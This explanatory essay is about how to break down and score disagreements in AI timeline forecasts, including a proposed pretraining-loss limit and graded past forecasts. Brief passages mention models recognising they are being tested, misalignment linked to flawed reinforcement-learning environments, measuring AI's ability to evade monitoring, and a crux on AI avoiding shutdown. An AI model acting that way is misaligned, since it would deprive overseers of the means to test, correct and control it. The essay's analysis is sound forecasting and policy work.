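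Kwa simplified because the AI Futures Model depends heavily on how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon gets. Changing that input can move the forecast for automated coding from 2028 to 2049. Kwa suspects that time horizons are too poorly defined to determine this number, and would rather measure how much AI speeds up researchers. Estimates of that speedup are also largely guesswork for now. Kwa assumed that AI had automated 25% to 50% of research tasks by January 2026, a speedup of 1.33x to 2x. In July, according to the summary in METR's *Notes*, Kwa argued that coding agents alone plausibly sped up Anthropic's researchers by more than 2x.

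Leaving an input out of a model doesn't settle a disagreement about it. Kwa's model has no superexponential growth in capability, never reaches full automation and doesn't treat research taste separately. Kwa chose these limits mostly to be conservative, and doesn't use the model to predict what happens after AI surpasses human researchers. But someone who expects superhuman research taste to cause a rapid takeoff can't represent that belief in this model. Before accepting a simpler model, each party should check that it can reproduce their own forecast, because if it can't, the model has left out something they disagree about.

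The smallest model that the AI Futures Project discusses has two inputs, the revenue of frontier AI companies and its growth rate. Revenue was about $20 billion at the end of 2025 and growing around 4.1x per year. At that rate, it would reach $100 trillion, most of the world's economic output, around the end of 2031. Both inputs are easy to check, but nobody knows what level of revenue would correspond to AGI, so two people could agree on everything in the model and still disagree about what the 2031 date means for AGI.

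### Plans that don't need a date

A conditional forecast can remove speed from a disagreement. A and B could each estimate the probability that AI automates 99% of AI research once effective compute is 10,000 times today's. They don't need a growth rate to do this, so any difference between their estimates is about how much effective compute the automation requires. They could also forecast when effective compute will reach that level, which isolates their disagreement about speed.

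Plans can be conditional in the same way. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 AI companies signed frontier safety commitments, and some developers have since published safety frameworks. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, these frameworks specify in advance which capabilities would pose intolerable risks without adequate safeguards. One example is the ability to help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. Open Philanthropy points out that such plans are compatible with a range of beliefs about AI progress, because the action depends on reaching a threshold. But it warns that the plans rely on accurate evaluations, and it thinks evaluations are not on track to fill that role.

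Speed matters to the plan again if a safeguard takes time to prepare. Suppose one takes two years. Effective compute grows 144-fold in that time at A's speed and 25-fold at B's, so a trigger 144-fold below the dangerous level gives at least two years' warning at either speed. If B is right, preparations will start 3.1 years ahead instead of two. The parties can agree on the earlier trigger without settling the growth rate, if B accepts that preparations may start 13 months too soon.

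Fixed thresholds also go out of date sooner when algorithms improve faster. IT之家 reports that Anthropic backed 10^26 FLOP as a starting point when it supported California's AI safety law, SB 53, and since June 2026 has recommended 10^25 for large developers. A tenfold cut offsets 2.1 years of algorithmic progress at 3x per year, or 1.3 years at 6x. Lawmakers who can't agree on the rate could schedule regular reviews and adjust the threshold to measured progress.

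### A limit based on pretraining loss

Jakub Pachocki published OpenAI's loss data in November 2026 to propose an agreement of this kind. Developers would commit to common limits based on loss and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's method of reading a model's chain of thought. Forecasters disagree about whether OpenAI will reach a loss of 0.70 in 2027 or 2028, but a limit at 0.70 would work the same way in either case.

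PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki named neither a first limit nor a date for the proposal. To choose a limit, developers would have to agree on which loss is dangerous. A dispute over that would be about the requirement, like the one between A and B over R. However, a METR employee whom thezvi quotes, speaking personally, considers loss a much better basis for limits than training compute, because a large part of the recent acceleration appears to come from using compute more efficiently.

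Kaplan welcomed the data and shared Anthropic's in return, but objected to using loss as a limit. The most basic objection is that loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning, so a limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, which is more capable. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan also objected that developers could respond by changing the training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays as capable, with almost no downside. They could also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and some evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents.

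Pachocki had already conceded the first objection in OpenAI's post, and the proposal includes other measurements that developers can choose. The worry about incentives is more serious because publishing more data won't remove it. Kaplan's evidence that these incentives would make models less safe is suggestive. IT之家 reports that automated misalignment scores fall as Anthropic's pretrained models get larger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. That would be a reason not to push developers towards smaller models, though Kaplan cautions that models' growing awareness of being tested complicates the comparison.

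Each company also measures loss on its own text. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that only the shapes of OpenAI's and Anthropic's curves are comparable, so a limit of 0.70 would mean something different at each company. Developers would need a shared test set before they could adopt a common limit.

Besides loss, Kaplan would track capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would check the results. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes an overlapping set of measurements, including the share of AI research that AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Someone who expects slow progress can support all of these proposals, since they have little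 downside if nothing dramatic happens.

Kaplan would combine them with a proposal from Dario Amodei under which developers would wait a set number of days before using a new frontier model for AI research. The amount of progress that wait covers also depends on speed. At the pace METR measured at Anthropic before October 2025, a 30-day wait covers about 1.2 points on the company's capability index, and at the pace since then it covers about 2.4. If developers want the wait to cover a fixed amount of progress, they have to shorten it as progress accelerates, which people worried about acceleration would be unlikely to choose.

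### Finding out why camps disagree

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) describes an adversarial collaboration organized by the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting methods. Twenty-two people with opposing views worked together to find the source of their disagreement. The concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, put the probability of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The skeptical group, mostly forecasters with strong track records, put it at 0.12%.

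The participants looked for cruxes, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers should bring the two groups closer together. One of the best was whether an evaluator such as METR would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Answering it would close only about 5% of the gap on average, or one percentage point out of twenty. In the example of A and B, settling the speed closes at least 41% of the gap. Their disagreement is easier to narrow because they already share an equation that connects the evidence to the conclusion, while the two groups in the study disagreed about what near-term evidence would imply for the rest of the century.

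The groups' forecasts were much closer on a longer timescale. The skeptics gave a median probability of 30% to a broader set of severe harms from AI over the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. Part of their disagreement therefore seems to be about when harm would come, but it is unclear how much, because the thousand-year question covers more outcomes as well as more years.

In the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to change society gradually, as earlier technologies did. In 2025 they joined Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleague Thomas Larsen to write *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which sets out statements both sides accept. They agreed that AI will be a normal technology until someone develops "strong AGI", and that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it arrived in the near future. This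 conditional agreement narrows much of the dispute to whether and when strong AGI will arrive. They also agreed on policies that make sense at either speed, including more transparency from developers and more government capacity to follow the industry.

In the joint statement, both sides expected most existing benchmarks to saturate soon and accepted that AI might still fail at mundane tasks, so neither result would favor one side over the other. A useful test would measure something they predict differently, such as how quickly companies hand over whole research projects to AI.

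### Where structure and speed don't separate

Attributing a gap to separate inputs is hardest when AI speeds up its own development. Suppose that every unit increase in the natural logarithm of effective compute adds a fraction s to the starting pace. The formula for A and B becomes

T = ln(1 + s × ln R) / (s × ln g)

where g is their initial growth in effective compute, 12x or 5x per year. If both accept an s of 0.1, A's forecast falls from 3.7 to 2.6 years and B's from 8.6 to 5.4. The gap shrinks from 4.9 years to 2.8, and speed's share of it rises from 52% to 60%. Neither of them changed a requirement or an initial growth rate, so the earlier attribution was only correct for a world without feedback.

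If A accepts the feedback and B doesn't, the gap grows to 6.0 years. B's equation has no feedback term, but B could instead use A's equation with s close to zero, so the disagreement can be described as one about structure or about the value of s. The parties should report the effect of the feedback on its own line rather than argue over which description is right.

In the AI Futures Model, different rates can turn slowing growth into accelerating growth even when the equations are identical, and a moderate change in one or two inputs is enough. After AI has fully automated AI research, improvements in research taste speed up further progress, while new ideas become harder to find. With Lifland's central inputs, and without extra compute or better coding, each doubling of the research speedup takes 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of the simulations, each doubling takes less time than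 the one before.

Comparing inputs also can't reveal a mistake that everyone shares. If A and B both left the same tenfold increase out of their requirements, A's date would be 11 months too early and B's 17 months too early, but the gap between the dates would be off by only six months. AI 2027 had a shared mistake of this kind. Lifland and Jurkovic entered quite different numbers into its model, but the model assumed for both of them that if AI doubled the speed of research, software efficiency would grow twice as fast indefinitely, even though improvements get harder to find. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* acknowledges that the team hadn't realized it was making this assumption.

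Shared data can have the same effect. In testimonials Epoch AI published with its 2025 impact report, Luke Muehlhauser of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving describes Epoch's reports as a frequent source of parameter values for an analysis of AI timelines. Lifland reports using the ECI to set the recent rate of software progress. Another contributor calls Epoch "highly trusted by all camps". That trust makes it easier to agree on a starting point, but an error in Epoch's figures would move many forecasts in the same direction.

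Kwa's model isn't an independent check on the AI Futures Model, because Kwa derived it from that model. Kwa used Epoch's estimates for near-term compute growth and approximated the AI Futures Model's compute projections after 2030. Kwa concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it. Two related models with similar dates only weakly support a claim about all reasonable models. METR's note also acknowledges that a test on data from before 2026 is probably impossible because AI had automated so little research by then.

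The parties should therefore vary the inputs they agree on as well as the ones they dispute. Someone should trace each agreed value to its source. If every citation of a value leads to the same database, it counts as a single estimate, and both sides should rerun their forecasts with a value obtained by a different method. Someone who rejects the shared model should also write a rival one, since a person looking for a missing term is more likely to find it than two people who have agreed on the equation.

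## Scoring past assumptions and revising them

A forecast can give the right date with the wrong growth rate. Suppose a forecaster expects effective compute to grow 3x per year and thinks a milestone needs 1,000 times today's level, which puts it 6.3 years away. If effective compute actually grows 6x per year and the milestone needs 78,000 times today's level, the milestone still arrives after 6.3 years. Someone who scored only the date would keep using 3x, and the next forecast could be years too late.

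To score the rate separately, compare the growth that happened with the growth that the forecaster assumed over the same period:

pace = ln(actual growth) / ln(assumed growth)

Here the pace is 1.63 times the assumed pace (ln 6 / ln 3). Each growth factor is relative to its own starting value, so an error in the starting value doesn't affect the score.

### OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time

In 2018, OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. OpenAI originally published the figure as 3.5 months, according to AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results*. Over four years, compute grows about 17,800-fold if it doubles every 3.4 months, and about 13,400-fold if it doubles every 3.5 months.

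Epoch AI later measured growth of 4.1x per year for notable models from 2010 to May 2024, a doubling time of about six months. Doubling every six months gives 256-fold growth in four years, so OpenAI's rate overstates the four-year result by a factor of about 70. The measured pace was 57% of the assumed pace, by the formula above.

Errors in the individual estimates can't explain this. OpenAI aimed for each estimate to be within a factor of two to three. Even if its figure for AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, was three times too low and its figure for AlphaGo Zero was three times too high, correcting both would raise the doubling time between them only to about 4.1 months.

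The choice of models and dates matters much more. OpenAI selected well-known results that used a lot of compute for their time, and its series ended with AlphaGo Zero, one of two Go programs that Epoch AI later excluded as atypical. OpenAI's numbers imply that AlphaGo Zero used about 1.5×10^23 FLOP. GPT-3, released about two and a half years later, used only twice as much, while the trend implied more than 400 times as much. The period also included an unusual change in how researchers trained models. Most results from 2012 to 2014 used one to eight GPUs, but by 2017 researchers had learned to spread training over very large numbers of them.

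Checking affordability would have exposed the problem in 2018. OpenAI believed that the largest runs used hardware costing a few million dollars, and compared this with a world hardware budget of $1 trillion a year. If $5 million of hardware was enough at the start and a dollar bought 1.3x more computing each year, the trend would have required the whole trillion in under six years. Carey warned in *Interpreting AI compute trends* (July 2018) that growth at this rate would soon become unaffordable.

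OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time was a fair description of the systems it chose, but a bad rate to project. OpenAI was more careful than many people who quoted the figure. It argued only that it would be a mistake to be confident the trend would stop soon, and cautioned that past trends can't show how long growth will last.

### The biological anchors report

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" used comparisons with the human brain and other biological quantities to estimate how much effective compute AGI would need. It then projected when developers would have that much, with a median date in the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares Cotra's rates with figures that John Crox took from Epoch AI in 2025. Cotra was close on growth in spending and on how fast computing would get cheaper, but did not account for training runs getting longer. The largest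 error was in algorithmic progress, which Cotra put at about 1.3x per year and Epoch AI at 3.0x. After five years, that difference alone makes the forecast of effective compute too low by a factor of 65.

Cotra explained the basis for the estimate, so the error can be traced. The main source was a study of image classifiers in which the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 1.68x per year. Cotra then lowered the rate by judgement, reasoning that researchers can optimize directly for a narrow benchmark but not for transformative AI. On a logarithmic scale, about 70% of the gap between 1.3x and 3.0x comes from the source and 30% from the adjustment. Astral Codex Ten attributes the error to the source's low target, because matching AlexNet had become easy and progress at the frontier was faster.

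Cotra wrote that algorithmic progress had received the least research of the model's four main components, and expected many readers to want a different adjustment for it. A forecaster with limited time should work first on influential inputs that are poorly researched, even if better data exist for the others.

The verdict depends on whether the later estimate is right. The whole published interval for pretraining, 1.8x to 6.3x, is above Cotra's figure, but Whitfill's first-pass correction for selection bias would lower the rate to 1.1x. The brain comparisons are even harder to score, because nobody will know how much effective compute AGI needs until someone builds it.

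### Forecasts from the past 18 months

More recent forecasters also tended to underestimate AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed predictions by superforecasters (people with strong records on geopolitical questions), the public, AI experts and company leaders, along with Todd's own. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. Experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and events they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

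| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

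The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an open problem as important as a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

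Todd gives two reasons for the slow forecasts. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a number halfway between the old and new trends. Todd also hadn't appreciated that a benchmark score rising from 2% to 4% reflects about as much progress as one rising from 10% to 20%. On the S-shaped curve behind the ECI, those gains are 0.71 and 0.81 in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), while going from 10% to 12% is only 0.20. Benchmark forecasts should therefore be scored in log-odds. Todd's FrontierMath forecasts of 32% for 2026 and 97% for 2030 imply a gain of about 1.1 log-odds units per year. The best score rose from 40% to 94% in about nine months, roughly four times that pace.

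These results don't show that every AI forecast is too slow. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Todd's revenue forecast of $225 billion for the end of 2026 may prove too high. Several of the misses concern mathematics and programming, so they are partly the same mistake counted more than once.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a survey of forecasts for 2025, which were more mixed in accuracy. Respondents expected a top score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified, a software-engineering benchmark, but the best score was 81%, according to *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026). Respondents also underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two.

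### AI 2027's grades

Lifland and Kokotajlo scored their AI 2027 scenario by estimating how fast each quantity had moved as a multiple of the predicted pace. A multiple of 1 means progress was on schedule.

| Date of grading | Progress relative to AI 2027 |
|---|---|
| February 2026 | About 65% |
| July 2026 | About 75% (preliminary) |
| August 2026 | 70% to 90% |

In AI 2027, AI takes over AI research during 2027, and this takeoff starts 21 months after the scenario came out. Dividing the 21 months by the 0.65 multiplier gives 32 months, which moves the start to late 2027 and the end to mid-2029. With slower expected growth in compute and staff, the authors' model put the takeoff between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

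The grade depends on how the authors combined the predictions. Averaging by category gave 58% to 66%, while averaging the individual predictions gave 75% and their median was 84%. Seven of the 15 predictions were about compute, which was mostly on schedule. The authors preferred to average by category because most of their uncertainty is about what a given amount of compute can achieve. That is reasonable, but anyone who plans to publish a single grade should choose the weights before seeing the results.

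METR's 80% time horizon rose at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the original model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the miscalculated curve on the published graph. Anyone scoring the forecast against the graph would have mistaken a plotting error for an error in the growth assumption.

The score for AI's contribution to software research was also misleading. When the group wrote AI 2027, it overestimated how much AI was already helping researchers. In a reply on Second Thoughts, one of the scenario's authors attributes the very low score mainly to the later correction of that estimate. For illustration, suppose the forecast had the speedup rising from 10% to 20%, and later evidence showed that it rose from 3% to 11%. The actual gain would be a tenth of the predicted 10 percentage points if measured from the original 10%, but eight tenths if measured from the corrected 3%.

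The group's assessment changed again in November 2026, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, based on METR's study of Anthropic, that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of AI 2027. This is consistent with the earlier grades because they averaged many quantities, and a scenario can be late on average but early on the quantity that drives its later chapters.

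The surprise in capability scores was smaller. Epoch AI's best ECI score has risen about 14 points per year since late 2024. On OpenAI's version of the index, the rise has been 16.4 points per year since August 2025, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Todd reports an outside estimate of about 161 for Claude Mythos in April, roughly on trend. At 14 points per year, the record would have reached about 169 in November. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch AI's index that month, setting a record five points, or about four months, ahead of the trend.

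### Naam's evidence from real use

The strongest evidence against extrapolating the benchmarks comes from work inside AI companies. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* estimates that AI agents at OpenAI succeed 80% of the time on research tasks that take a person about 16 minutes. For agents at Google, the estimate is about nine minutes. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Time horizons inferred from ECI scores are 33 times the OpenAI figure and 41 times the Google figure, and AI 2027's are more than 100 times as long.

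A constant gap would leave the growth rate unchanged. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), argues that even if its measurements are off by a factor of ten, the trend still leads within a decade to agents that can do tasks lasting days or weeks. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 22 months at 131 days each. Naam accepts this arithmetic but argues that the gap is also widening, since OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts.

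OpenAI's data can support either fast or slow growth, depending on the success rate used to define the horizon. On the METR-style curve fitted earlier to agents' success rates, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months between March and October. The 80% horizon rose only from 13 to 16 minutes, a doubling time of about 19 months. The curve became flatter, as it would if agents learned to finish more long tasks but remained unreliable on short ones. The 80% values are rough because the fit uses no tasks shorter than two hours.

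The choice of success rate doesn't explain everything, since the 80% horizon on METR's own tasks has also grown quickly. It was 25 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025, according to tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, and four hours for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026, according to Naam. The kind of work must matter too. METR chose tasks that a computer can score, and few of them penalize mistakes or require cooperation, as Witkin points out. Inside OpenAI, agents succeeded on 79% of requests to monitor training runs but only 25% of requests to write code for running models. Reinforcement learning could raise scores on easily checked tasks much faster than on the rest of a researcher's work.

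Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate, so the success rate understates progress if they give better agents harder tasks and overstates it if they learn which tasks suit agents. OpenAI warns that the mix of tasks may have changed. Its method has changed too, so a forecaster shouldn't treat its September and November data as one series. In the September data, an AI classifier judged success, and over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

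Naam's data are good evidence against treating 12 hours on a benchmark as 12 hours of a researcher's job. They are weaker evidence about long-term growth, because the OpenAI trend covers only a few months and the Google figure is for a single period. In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania cites Naam's chart in reply to a critic who had inferred very short timelines from METR's trend, the ECI and RE-Bench. It is fair to cite the chart for the current real-world horizon, but it can't yet establish how fast that horizon will grow. Someone forecasting automated research should start from OpenAI's data and show results for both growth rates.

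### A rule for revising

Forecasters can revise too late by defending an old rate or too often by chasing each release. A rule written in advance helps with both problems:

1. Re-estimate on fixed dates, for example every quarter for capability and every year for training compute, with the same inclusion rule and code.
2. Between those dates, revise only if a listed trigger occurs. Suitable triggers are two separate pretraining runs in a row outside the forecast's 80% range, a correction to the data, or the disclosure of a number that the forecaster had guessed.
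3. Decide whether the surprise concerns the level, the growth rate or the requirement, and change only that.
4. Add a dated entry to a log, with the old value, the new value and the reason.
5. Keep scoring the old versions as well as the new one.

Requiring two surprises in a row greatly reduces false alarms. If the forecast is right, each new model has a 10% chance of scoring above its 80% range. With eight independent releases a year, the chance of at least one such score is 57%, but the chance of two in a row is about 6%. The rule also delays detection of a real acceleration by one release.

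A single model also has limited influence on a fitted slope. If n models are spread evenly over T years, a new one that scores r points above the line raises the slope by at most about

6 × r / (n × T)

In a trend fitted to 20 models over two years, Fable 5.2's five extra points would raise the ECI slope from 14 to less than 15 points per year. The trend's level could still need a larger revision. If the five points are permanent, every forecast date becomes about four months earlier, even if the rate stays the same.

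One reaction to GPT-5 shows what can happen without such a guard. In the discussion on tdo's page, a reader took the model's 25-minute horizon as strong evidence against AI 2027's superexponential curve, which put the horizon at four hours at the end of 2025. Anthropic's Mythos reached that level only a few months later, and the curve had been miscalculated anyway. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, handled the same release better. Greenblatt had thought an eight-hour horizon was possible by August, recorded that it hadn't happened, and compared that year's doubling time of about 135 days with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically.

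In January 2026, Cotra forecast a 50% horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. Less than two months later, after METR measured about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The interval for that measurement ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so it was consistent with almost no progress since January and also with a level well above the year-end forecast. Under the rule above, Cotra would have recorded the surprise and waited for another model before changing the growth rate.

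Triggers work best when they name a number. In spring 2026, Todd listed five indicators to check over the next three months, including whether Mythos would reach an 80% horizon of about six hours. Naam reports four hours, a partial confirmation. Without the six-hour figure, that result would have been easy to describe afterwards as either a success or a failure. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), which grades an essay that predicted AGI by 2027, goes further by stating what evidence would reverse each of its verdicts.

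The AI Futures Project comes close to this rule in practice. It planned quarterly updates and published them in April, August and November, with reasons for each change. A log of Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding would begin like this:

| Date of entry | Median | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Late 2029 | Starting forecast |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | New METR tasks and models; doubling time cut from 5.5 to 4 months; required horizon cut from 3 years to 1 |
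| August 2026 | November 2027 | Coding speedups and revenue added as forecasting methods |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives the April reasons, which combine faster growth, a lower requirement and a change in measurement due to METR's switch to new tasks. At a constant four-month doubling time, cutting the requirement from three years to one brings the date forward by about six months, even if AI progresses no faster. The August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), clarified that the dates assume development as fast as is technically feasible. A log should mark such clarifications so that nobody later counts them as evidence of acceleration.

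The November revision was much larger. In August, Kokotajlo's version of the model put the chance of an AI-driven acceleration of at least 1.7 times by November below 4%. Such an unlikely outcome is a legitimate reason for a revision, but the 1.7 figure is uncertain. METR's range for Anthropic's total acceleration starts at 1.3 times. At that low end, if AI caused 80% of the acceleration on a logarithmic scale, its contribution was only about 1.2 times.

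Lifland and colleagues also showed how much a forecast can depend on a single observation. When they kept only the model runs that matched a 1.7-fold acceleration in November, the median date for an AI that outperforms the best human researchers at AI research was February 2027. The median moved later when they also required the runs to match an estimated 1.2-fold acceleration in May. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi thought the revisions went in the right direction but that some people were overreacting, and argued that forecasters should have made many of these updates months earlier.
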